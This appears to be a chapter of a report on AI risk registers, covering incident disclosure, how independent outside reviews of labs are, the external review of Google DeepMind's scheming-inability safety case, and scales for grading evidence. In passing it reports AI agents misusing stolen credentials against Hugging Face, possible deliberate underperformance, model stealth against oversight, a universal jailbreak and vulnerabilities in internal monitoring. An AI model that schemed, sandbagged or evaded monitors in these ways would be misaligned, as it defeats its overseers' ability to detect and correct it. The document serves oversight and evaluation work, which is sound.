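An incident reaches a register only if someone notices it, traces it to a model and discloses it. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm came three days later and concerned its internal systems. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, when the companies compared findings and found the same stolen credentials in both investigations. If Hugging Face had been less watchful, finding the link might have taken much longer.

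Where a provider looks also affects what it finds. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access to the long-running model several weeks earlier. That statement covered a closely monitored deployment. The attack had happened a week before the statement in research evaluations, where OpenAI monitored models' reasoning much less.

Wijk and colleagues were aware that their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. A provider with many published incidents may therefore be more open than its competitors rather than more dangerous, so a register should not rank companies by the number of published incidents.

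A lack of known incidents can be weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose a serious incident would become known 30% of the time and false reports are negligible. Having no known incidents then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which lowers a 50% belief that an incident has happened only to 41%. If monitoring and disclosure would reveal 95% of such incidents, the belief would fall to 5%. "No known incidents" is therefore informative only alongside an estimate of how likely the provider was to learn of one.

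For an entry on criminals who use a model for cyberattacks, the wording could be: "We confirmed no attacks between March and August 2026 in the 60% of traffic that we are allowed to analyse. Our monitor caught 81% of cyber cases in a difficult test set. We have no data on users who opted out, and we have not lowered the estimated number of attempts."

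## Outside reviews and the independence of evidence

The Hugging Face incident is easier to judge because METR and Redwood Research examined the same agents as OpenAI and reached a different view of the agents' motives. Any risk entry can benefit from an outside check, but evidence can be independent in several senses. For each piece of evidence, a provider should record who ran the test, who chose and paid them, and whether the evidence shares data, methods or assumptions with the rest of the entry.

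A test can look independent on one of these questions but not on another. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind paid outside organisations, which it did not name, to test Gemini 2.5 Pro. The testers chose their own methods, but the company's experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports, so the company made the judgement that would go into a risk entry.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access and tokens. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, 12 were done in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that disliked METR's findings would therefore have no payment to withhold, but it could refuse access to its next model.

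Dependence through shared data is harder to spot. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR did the analysis, but it used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. If Anthropic had elicited its newest models' capabilities better than its older models', both METR's estimate and Anthropic's would be too high. The testing contractor that Meta and Google shared could likewise have introduced the same error into both companies' results.

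Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. This review may catch mistakes in the argument, but a hidden flaw in Claude could distort both the review and the behaviour under review.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. The company argues that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause such harm: the stealth of the most skilled humans (*S*) and basic situational awareness (*A*), meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. It then uses tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of them:

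*severe harm requires S and A; the model lacks S or lacks A*.

The argument depends on the claim that harm requires both abilities. If that claim is right, the argument still holds when one set of tests fails, because lacking either ability would be enough to prevent harm.

Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety-engineering method for breaking a case into claims, arguments and evidence and finding "defeaters", doubts that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone to avoid groupthink. The team then worked out its own routes to severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the team.

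Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees. Since the case did not define severe harm, the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

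The reviewers then looked for severe harms that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' threshold, and both incidents were accidents, whereas the safety case is about deliberate harm. Still, the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do severe damage before anyone reacts, so a model that wanted to cause such damage might not need to stay hidden afterwards.

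#### Why the evidence was only moderate

Barrett and colleagues asked whether the tasks in each set of tests represent the ability in question, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the result carries over to real use. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth it would need in deployment. The results for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

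They argue against relying on the evaluations because the situational-awareness tests were narrow and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggests. They also argue that Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, or specified which tools and how much accumulated context it would have in deployment.

The reviewers reasoned using likelihood ratios but reported their answers in words, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

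Overlap between tests affects how much their results should change a reviewer's estimate. Suppose a model fails five stealth tests, and each failure alone halves the odds that it is capable of stealth. If the tests are independent, a reviewer who started at 50% should now put the chance at 3%. If all five tests measure the same thing, the chance is still 33%. The right answer lies between these figures, and without data on how often the tests err together, each reviewer has to guess where.

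More precise numbers would also not have addressed the main disputes, which were about whether the tasks measure stealth and whether the results transfer. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the exercise's outputs directly useful.

Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, and some of the review's objections, such as those to departures from that framework's preferred format for arguments, will carry less weight with people who do not use it. To counter the developer's bias, the reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, so their paper is not a neutral estimate of the risk. The points about missing definitions and the CrowdStrike example do not depend on the framework or on that aim.

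### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has had much more access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and other material, and Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published it along with an internal review. Four more reviews followed in 2026:

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Outcome |
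|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Anthropic revised its report, and METR reviewed both versions |
| May | Automated research, February report | The report and non-public material | METR found the conclusion poorly supported, even with the expected revisions |
| October | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal report only | METR made minor changes and kept all its conclusions |
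| November | Automated research, August report | Private report and extensive internal data | METR agreed that risk was low but thought the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold |

In May, much of the criticism concerned a staff survey about how useful the model was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. These objections concern the evidence for the risk level, and the level could still be right. A register should mark the survey as weak evidence and widen the range around the estimate until better evidence is available.

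Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the veto makes a series of favourable reviews harder to interpret, because readers would never see one that a company had blocked.

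In November, METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. Readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning, so a risk entry that cites the assessment should treat its conclusion as the judgement of well-informed outsiders.

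### Outside tests in one system card

A system card may cite outside evidence for some risks but not others. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was well below its human engineers at AI research, and said METR's testing was consistent with this. The card's summary cites no outside testers for its finding that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but had not reached the threshold for novel ones.

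| Finding in the June card | Who ran the tests cited in the summary | How to mark it in a register |
|---|---|---|
| AI research ability is well below that of human engineers | Anthropic and METR | Outside test agrees; Anthropic gave the access |
| Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons not reached | Anthropic | Provider's judgement; no outside test cited |

An outside group may have tested biological skills without this appearing in the summary, so "no outside test cited" is more accurate than "no outside test". The gap also affects the next model, because in July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5's chemical and biological risk did not exceed Mythos 5's and applied the same protections as for Opus 4.8. An error in the Mythos 5 assessment could make the Opus 5 entry wrong too. For cyberattacks, the Opus 5 card also included tests by UK AISI.

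The same division seems to hold for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation, but no outside test of the model's biological risk seems to have appeared.

Agreement from an outside tester also needs careful interpretation. METR's June testing supported Anthropic's conclusion about AI research, but its November review was less reassuring. The June result may still have been right, because the later review had far more data and may have covered stronger models. A register should record what access the evaluator had for each result, so that readers can see why two findings from the same evaluator differ.

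When a safeguard is repaired, it matters who checked the repair as well as who found the fault. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns confirmed this, but Transformer argues that the public still can't know whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders ran both tests, but OpenAI organised the second, so a risk entry should list the two results separately rather than as one outside confirmation.

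### Embedded evaluators and audit duties

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. That month, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

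Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

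The companies and evaluators also disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

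On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were now working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes their access as close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, privileged legal communications and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive. These terms are much better for readers than those of METR's October review.

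OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of alignment tests for six weeks.
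- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, because the access is nowhere near an employee's and nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so.

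Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an embedded team should not treat hearing no concerns from staff as strong evidence that there are none.

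Laws could make outside review depend less on a company's goodwill. The EU Code already requires signatories to use external evaluators, with exceptions, and Illinois will impose an audit duty from 2028. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators. Such a duty ensures that a review happens, but the review is independent only if the rules also settle who picks the auditor, who pays and what the auditor may publish.

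### Whether insiders elicit better

One objection to relying on outsiders is that a provider's own staff can get more out of a model because they know which settings work, can fine-tune the model and have more time. OpenAI's result on ARC-AGI-3, where two settings nearly tripled the score, supports this. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks. A low score from an outside tester may therefore reflect poor elicitation.

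But much of this advantage comes from access, which a provider can also give to outside reviewers. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to OpenAI's own harness. Despite this access, METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams to publish its post.

Insiders also miss problems that outsiders find. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, and METR reports a similar result from a joint exercise with Redwood Research at OpenAI. Insiders may have less reason to keep looking because a higher capability score can bring costly safeguards or delay a release.

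Test scores are lower bounds on what a model can do, so a provider can combine inside and outside results. Suppose the provider's testers get the model to solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and outside testers get it to solve only 45, including 8 that the provider's testers missed. Together they have shown that the model can solve 68. The outside testers raised the bound despite their lower score because they tried different methods. If they had used only the provider's harness and prompts, they would probably have solved fewer new tasks and repeated some of the provider's mistakes. Outside testers should therefore run both the provider's set-up, to match its elicitation, and their own, to find what it missed.

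Outside reviewers are scarce. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its embedded team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams and rotating staff. With so few reviewers, a provider gains most by directing them to severe risks for which it has only its own tests. In the June card, they would review the finding on novel chemical and biological weapons.

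## Scales for grading the evidence behind an entry

A risk entry may cite a small trial, the provider's own red teaming and an outside review. A grade is a label that summarises how far readers can trust a risk level based on such a mixture.

The evidence grade is separate from the risk level, since a provider can have strong evidence that a risk is high or almost no evidence that it is low. It also differs from a safety score for the model. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) rates chatbots from Poor to Excellent by how well they resist requests for dangerous or illegal help. An Excellent rating describes a chatbot's answers to the test prompts, and the provider still has to judge how strongly those answers support a claim about, say, biological weapons.

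### What a grade should reflect

| Property | Question for the grader | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | Does the test measure the step in the risk model or only something related? | Exam questions as evidence about manipulation |
| Statistical strength | How much does the result change the odds, and how wide is its interval? | Nine completions among 153 novices |
| Elicitation | Did testers at least match the attacker's tools, skill and budget? | A cap of 2.5 million tokens on long cyber tasks |
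| Age | Do the model, test and safeguards still match the current ones? | Results from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview |
| Independence | Could one mistake affect this result and the other evidence? | Two companies with the same testing contractor |

How well a model was elicited and how old the test is matter much more for null results than for successes, because a success stays valid when methods improve. The grader should therefore write down the claim before grading the evidence, since the same test can be strong evidence that a model can do one task and weak evidence that it cannot do another.

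*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) has a similar list that adds reproducibility and negative evidence, such as failed cases. It also links each level of evidence to the wording a researcher may use. At the lowest level, a researcher may write only that an AI system proposed a possible mechanism. A claim that a finding can support a new drug needs evidence of safety and outside validation.

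### GRADE

AI researchers who need a grading scale often borrow one from medicine. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates how certain reviewers can be about an effect, such as a drug's effect on heart attacks, as high, moderate, low or very low. *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*, a medical review, reprints the official definitions. "High" means that reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means that the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate.

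As Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 4*, randomised trials start at high. Other studies usually start at low. *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings*, a protocol for a medical review, defines five reasons for lowering the grade:

- Risk of bias: flaws in a study's design, conduct or analysis distort its result.
- Imprecision: small samples leave a wide interval around the estimate.
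- Inconsistency: studies disagree, and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the participants, treatments, comparisons or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- Publication bias: journals publish positive results more often and faster than negative ones.

Reviewers can also raise a grade, for example when an effect is large or grows with the dose, according to *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease*.

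Directness and statistical strength have close counterparts in GRADE's list, and poor elicitation is a kind of bias. Age and independence have no category of their own. GRADE also covers two problems that are easy to forget when keeping a register. The two prompt-injection benchmarks that gave opposite results for the same models would raise a concern about inconsistency, and a series of favourable reviews that the company had the right to veto would raise one about publication bias.

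*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods for sending each request to a suitable model, applied GRADE to machine-learning benchmarks. It started performance comparisons at low certainty because researchers had chosen their own baselines, and every comparison ended at low or very low. A provider that grades its own benchmark evidence honestly should expect similar results.

Some borrowed scales rank types of evidence instead. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) places systematic reviews at level 1, controlled experiments at level 2, individual cases at level 4 and expert judgement at level 5. This order works badly for capability claims, because a small controlled experiment that found nothing would outrank a verified case of a model helping with a chemical weapon, even though that case shows that the model can help.

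GRADE also connects certainty to decisions. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) advises making strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and conditional ones in nearly all other cases. By analogy, a provider with low-certainty evidence could more easily justify a limited release with an expiry date than an open one.

### R-BED

R-BED, Srivastava's method for linking evidence to decisions, classes each claim as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable, and has no overall score. Classing a claim as "not applicable" requires a written reason that others can review. "Supported" applies only to the versions, users, conditions and period that the test covered.

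Srivastava records who produced the evidence on a separate scale. I0 is self-assessment by the team that builds or runs the system, I1 is assessment by a separate team under the same management, I2 by an independent function within the organisation, and I3 by an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. Another scale grades safeguards. At L0 the safeguard merely exists, at L1 reviewers have checked its design, at L2 it has met thresholds fixed before testing, and at L3 an independent party has verified those results. If a harm would be severe or irreversible, self-assessment alone is not enough, and a safeguard counts only at L2 or above.

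An invented agent that pays refunds shows how the statuses work. Testers forced it to attempt 25 refunds above its limit, and none went through. The upper bound on the failure rate was still 13.7%, above the threshold of 10%, so the claim that the safeguard works remained unresolved. After the developer added another control, an independent reviewer forced 60 attempts. Again none went through, which lowered the bound to 6.0% and made the claim supported. (These are two-sided intervals, which give slightly higher bounds than the one-sided formula used earlier.)

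Srivastava is just as strict about the strength of a safeguard. Suppose harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The formula used earlier, *c = 1 − r/u*, gives a strength of 96%. If the grader uses the highest plausible rate with the safeguard and the lowest plausible rate without it, the strength falls to 59%. A provider that needs safeguards to block 95% of a model's help would then fall well short, despite passing on the first estimate.

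Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether R-BED improves decisions, and warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system.

### AgentStripes

Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, give each released version of an AI agent between 0 and 7 stripes. They rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether the agent stops after a set number of steps. Each rating then earns a credit that depends on the evidence behind it:

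*score = 100 × Σ w (r/3) e / Σ w*,

where *r* is the rating, *e* the evidence credit and *w* a weight from 1 to 3 for severity. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe, but the agent also has to pass gates. The table shows the credits and the most stripes an agent can have if its safety behaviours have no stronger evidence than this.

| Evidence | Credit | Most stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 | 2 |
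| Code or configuration | 0.70 | 2 |
| The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 | 4 |
| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | 6 |
| The assessor's own test environment | 1.00 | 6 |
| Testing independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 | 7 |

Independent checking earns no extra credit and is required only for the seventh stripe. Naik and colleagues argue that credit reflects how strongly a rating was checked, and that who checked it is a separate matter. For severe risks, this requirement seems to come too late, because a developer could reach six stripes with a test suite it wrote and published itself. Srivastava's rule suits a risk register better because it requires more than self-assessment as soon as the possible harm is severe.

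The gates are needed because a good rating can make up for weak evidence in the score. A strong safeguard that the developer has only described scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, while an adequate one that assessors can see in the code scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47.

The researchers applied the scale to 30 public agents, using only the agents' code and documentation, so none could receive more than two stripes. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 had no definite level because the language models used as judges were not given the necessary files. When new judges graded the same evidence, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. In a separate comparison, where the evidence usually changed along with the judges, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. A register's keeper should therefore settle the list of evidence before grading and record it with the grade.

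### Assurance levels for audits

Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) extends this idea to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about an AI company.

An AAL-1 audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's own statements. It can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests but can miss those that need sophisticated elicitation. At AAL-2, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence, repeat a sample of the company's tests and look for deliberate underperformance. They can still miss problems in areas they did not sample. AAL-3 takes years, with full access to the models and continuous monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to detect active deception, partly through checks of the computing hardware. Brundage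 and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026. The two to three weeks that outside evaluators had with GPT-5 before its release fit AAL-1. One of the paper's sample conclusions for that level is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. Such a null result, obtained with limited elicitation, is weak evidence that the model cannot help.

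| Scale | What receives the grade | Role of independence | What happens as evidence ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Studies of one effect | No category of its own | No category of its own |
| R-BED | One claim about a system | Separate scale; more than self-assessment for severe harms | Review dates, and retests after relevant changes |
| AgentStripes | One released version of an agent | Gate to the top level | Lapses with each new release |
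| AALs | An audit's conclusions | Stricter at each level | Findings lapse when their assumptions fail |

These scales mostly define independence by who did the work. Two outside teams using the same faulty test environment would both rank highly for independence in R-BED but make the same mistake. Brundage and colleagues address this only at AAL-4, which requires several audit teams with no shared dependencies.

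### Rules for combining evidence

Two independent tests with a likelihood ratio of 4 each combine to 16. If one test repeats the other, the ratio stays at 4, which is the same problem as with the overlapping stealth tests in Google DeepMind's safety case. The general rule is

*ratio for both = ratio for A × ratio for B given A*.

For a pure duplicate, the last term is 1. It is usually somewhere between 1 and the ratio for B alone, and few providers have the data to estimate it. Before multiplying, they can at least check for duplicates by listing the model version, question set, harness, scoring program, contractor and data source behind each item. If two items share one of these, the cautious choice for null results is to count them once until someone shows that their errors differ. METR's and Anthropic's estimates of Anthropic's progress would fail this check because both used the same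 version of a capability index.

Weakest-link and averaging rules are simpler alternatives. The table applies all three rules to two independent tests of the same claim, and to an argument that needs three claims to be true, when the provider is 95%, 95% and 60% sure of them.

| Rule | Two tests of one claim (ratios 4 and 1.5) | Three claims that must all hold |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 6 | 54%, if the claims are independent |
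| Take the weakest | 1.5 | 60% |
| Average | 2.75 | 83% |
| Correct answer | 6 | Between 50% and 60% |

Multiplying gives the right answer for several tests of one claim. With the other two rules, adding the weaker test lowers the result below the 4 that the stronger test gives alone, even though both tests point the same way. If an argument needs every claim to hold, its probability is at most that of its weakest claim. The lower limit of 50% assumes that the claims' failures overlap as little as possible. Srivastava uses bounds of this type for safeguards. If two safeguards fail 10% and 20% of the time, they fail together between 0% and 10% of the time, whereas assuming independence would give 2%.

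Averaging is wrong in both situations, and for the three claims it hides the doubtful one. AgentStripes averages but uses gates to limit the problem. The ML Test Score, a checklist for machine-learning systems that Naik and colleagues cite as a precedent, takes the lowest of four section scores so that a team cannot neglect any section. A register can combine likelihood ratios within each claim and then grade the entry by the least supported of the claims it needs.

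### The biology entry, graded

We can now fill in the example entry on a novice who makes a known biological agent. Its risk level and safeguard figures come from the invented register used earlier, but the trials and benchmark counts are real.

An illustrative rule adapted from GRADE is enough to grade the evidence behind an entry. Evidence from a direct test starts at high, and indirect evidence starts at low. The grade drops one level for each serious weakness and two for each very serious one. Judgement without any test counts as very low.

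| Field | Content | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk level | 0.6 added incidents a year, compared with internet use alone; assumes that half of the novices never obtain materials and a laboratory | Very low, because of the materials row |
| Key risk indicator | Novices' success at laboratory tasks with the model. Six popular benchmarks contain only 17 relevant questions among 194,955 | Not yet measured for this model |
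| Test results: planning | Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks (2.63 to 6.87) | Moderate: the trial tested other models |
| Test results: laboratory work | Estimated uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35) | Low: wide interval, models from 2025 |
| Test results: materials and set-up | No test found; the laboratory trial supplied both | Very low: judgement only |
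| Safeguards and key control indicator | Refusal training, an output classifier and identity checks together let 2% of the harm through | Low: only the provider tested them, and most novices in the planning trial easily got sensitive information despite safeguards |
| Outside review | No outside test cited, as in the summary of Anthropic's June card for chemical and biological weapons | Already counted against the safeguards |
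| Mapping between indicators | At an inherent level of 0.6, safeguards must stop 91.7% of the harm; at 1.2, 95.8% | Arithmetic |
| Residual risk level | 0.012 added incidents a year; tolerance 0.05 | Very low |
| Action plan | Repeat the laboratory trial with the current model; commission an outside test of the safeguards | – |

The residual level is only about a quarter of the tolerance, but it rests on a guess about materials. The provider can remove that guess by assuming that materials stop nobody. The inherent level then doubles to 1.2 and the residual level to 0.024, which is still within tolerance. The evidence grade rises to low because the argument no longer depends on the guess. The provider can treat the number of attempts the same way, since no test covers that either.

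A low grade would still not support an open release under the stricter schemes. By analogy with GRADE, the decision should be conditional. Srivastava would class the claim as unresolved, which rules out full deployment when the harm is severe. Srivastava also credits only safeguards that work outside the model's own judgement, which excludes refusal training. The other two safeguards alone let 5% through, and the residual level is 0.06, above the tolerance.

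### How the grade changes

Each row of the next table starts from the more cautious version of the entry and covers one event, except the last row, which builds on the row before it.

| Event | Effect on the evidence | Residual level | Grade for "within tolerance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.024 | Low |
| The provider releases a much more capable model | The laboratory trial and safeguard tests now describe an older model | Unknown until someone retests | Very low |
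| A jailbreak defeats refusal training | Safeguards let 5% through | 0.06 | Claim withdrawn |
| Model M, on which the classifier is built, fails | Safeguards let 20% through | 0.24 | Claim withdrawn |
| Outside testers confirm the safeguards | Safeguard evidence rises to moderate | 0.024 | Low, because of the laboratory trial |
| A larger trial of the current model then finds little uplift | Laboratory evidence rises to high | 0.024 or less | Moderate |

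Testing the safeguards again does not raise the entry's grade while the old laboratory trial remains the weakest evidence, so the grade helps the provider decide what to test next. After the jailbreak, the evidence that refusal training failed is strong even though the figure of 0.06 is rough. The provider should act on that evidence without waiting for a better estimate.

In R-BED, each item of evidence lists the components it depends on and how critical each one is, so a change affects only the evidence that depends on the changed component. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence and returns the claim to unresolved. A minor change to the same component calls for a retest, and a small patch calls for a review. Srivastava acknowledges that many small patches can add up to a large change without ever triggering a retest. A provider could close this gap by also setting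 a limit on the total number of patches.

### Are the grades accurate?

Even GRADE ratings are weak predictors of which findings will last. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2015) tested a version of GRADE used by American review centres. Pairs of researchers graded 160 bodies of evidence, and their agreement was only moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect). The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58 for predicting which estimates would stay stable as new studies appeared, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Estimates graded high changed more often than expected, and many low grades appeared too strict.

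The AI scales have been tested even less. Naik and colleagues set their credits, weights and thresholds by their own judgement. When they relaxed the safety threshold, the levels of 13 of the 30 agents changed, whereas varying the weights changed at most one. The thresholds therefore have the most influence on the scale's results, but nobody has checked them against actual harm.

Another objection is that grades invite false precision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably put an absolute probability on confidence in a safety case. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case reported their conclusions in words. But words also hide uncertainty, because two graders can mean different things by "moderate". Naik and colleagues ask assessors to report a level only with its range, the date, the versions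 of the method and the judges, and who did the assessment. A risk entry could do the same and show the five properties beside the grade, so that readers who disagree with it can see which judgement they would change.

Providers can also earn high grades by making narrow claims. For example, "None of these 520 prompts produced a harmful output" is almost certain but is only weak evidence about biological weapons risk. Graders can prevent this by grading the claim needed to justify the residual risk level, even if the provider stated an easier one.

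Providers can best answer the calibration objection by collecting the missing data. A provider can record every grade with its date and later count how many claims it had to withdraw. To show at 95% confidence that it withdraws fewer than 5% of its high-graded claims, it would need 59 independent high-graded claims with no withdrawals. Few registers will contain that many, so providers would have to pool their records, which would require them to use the same scale.
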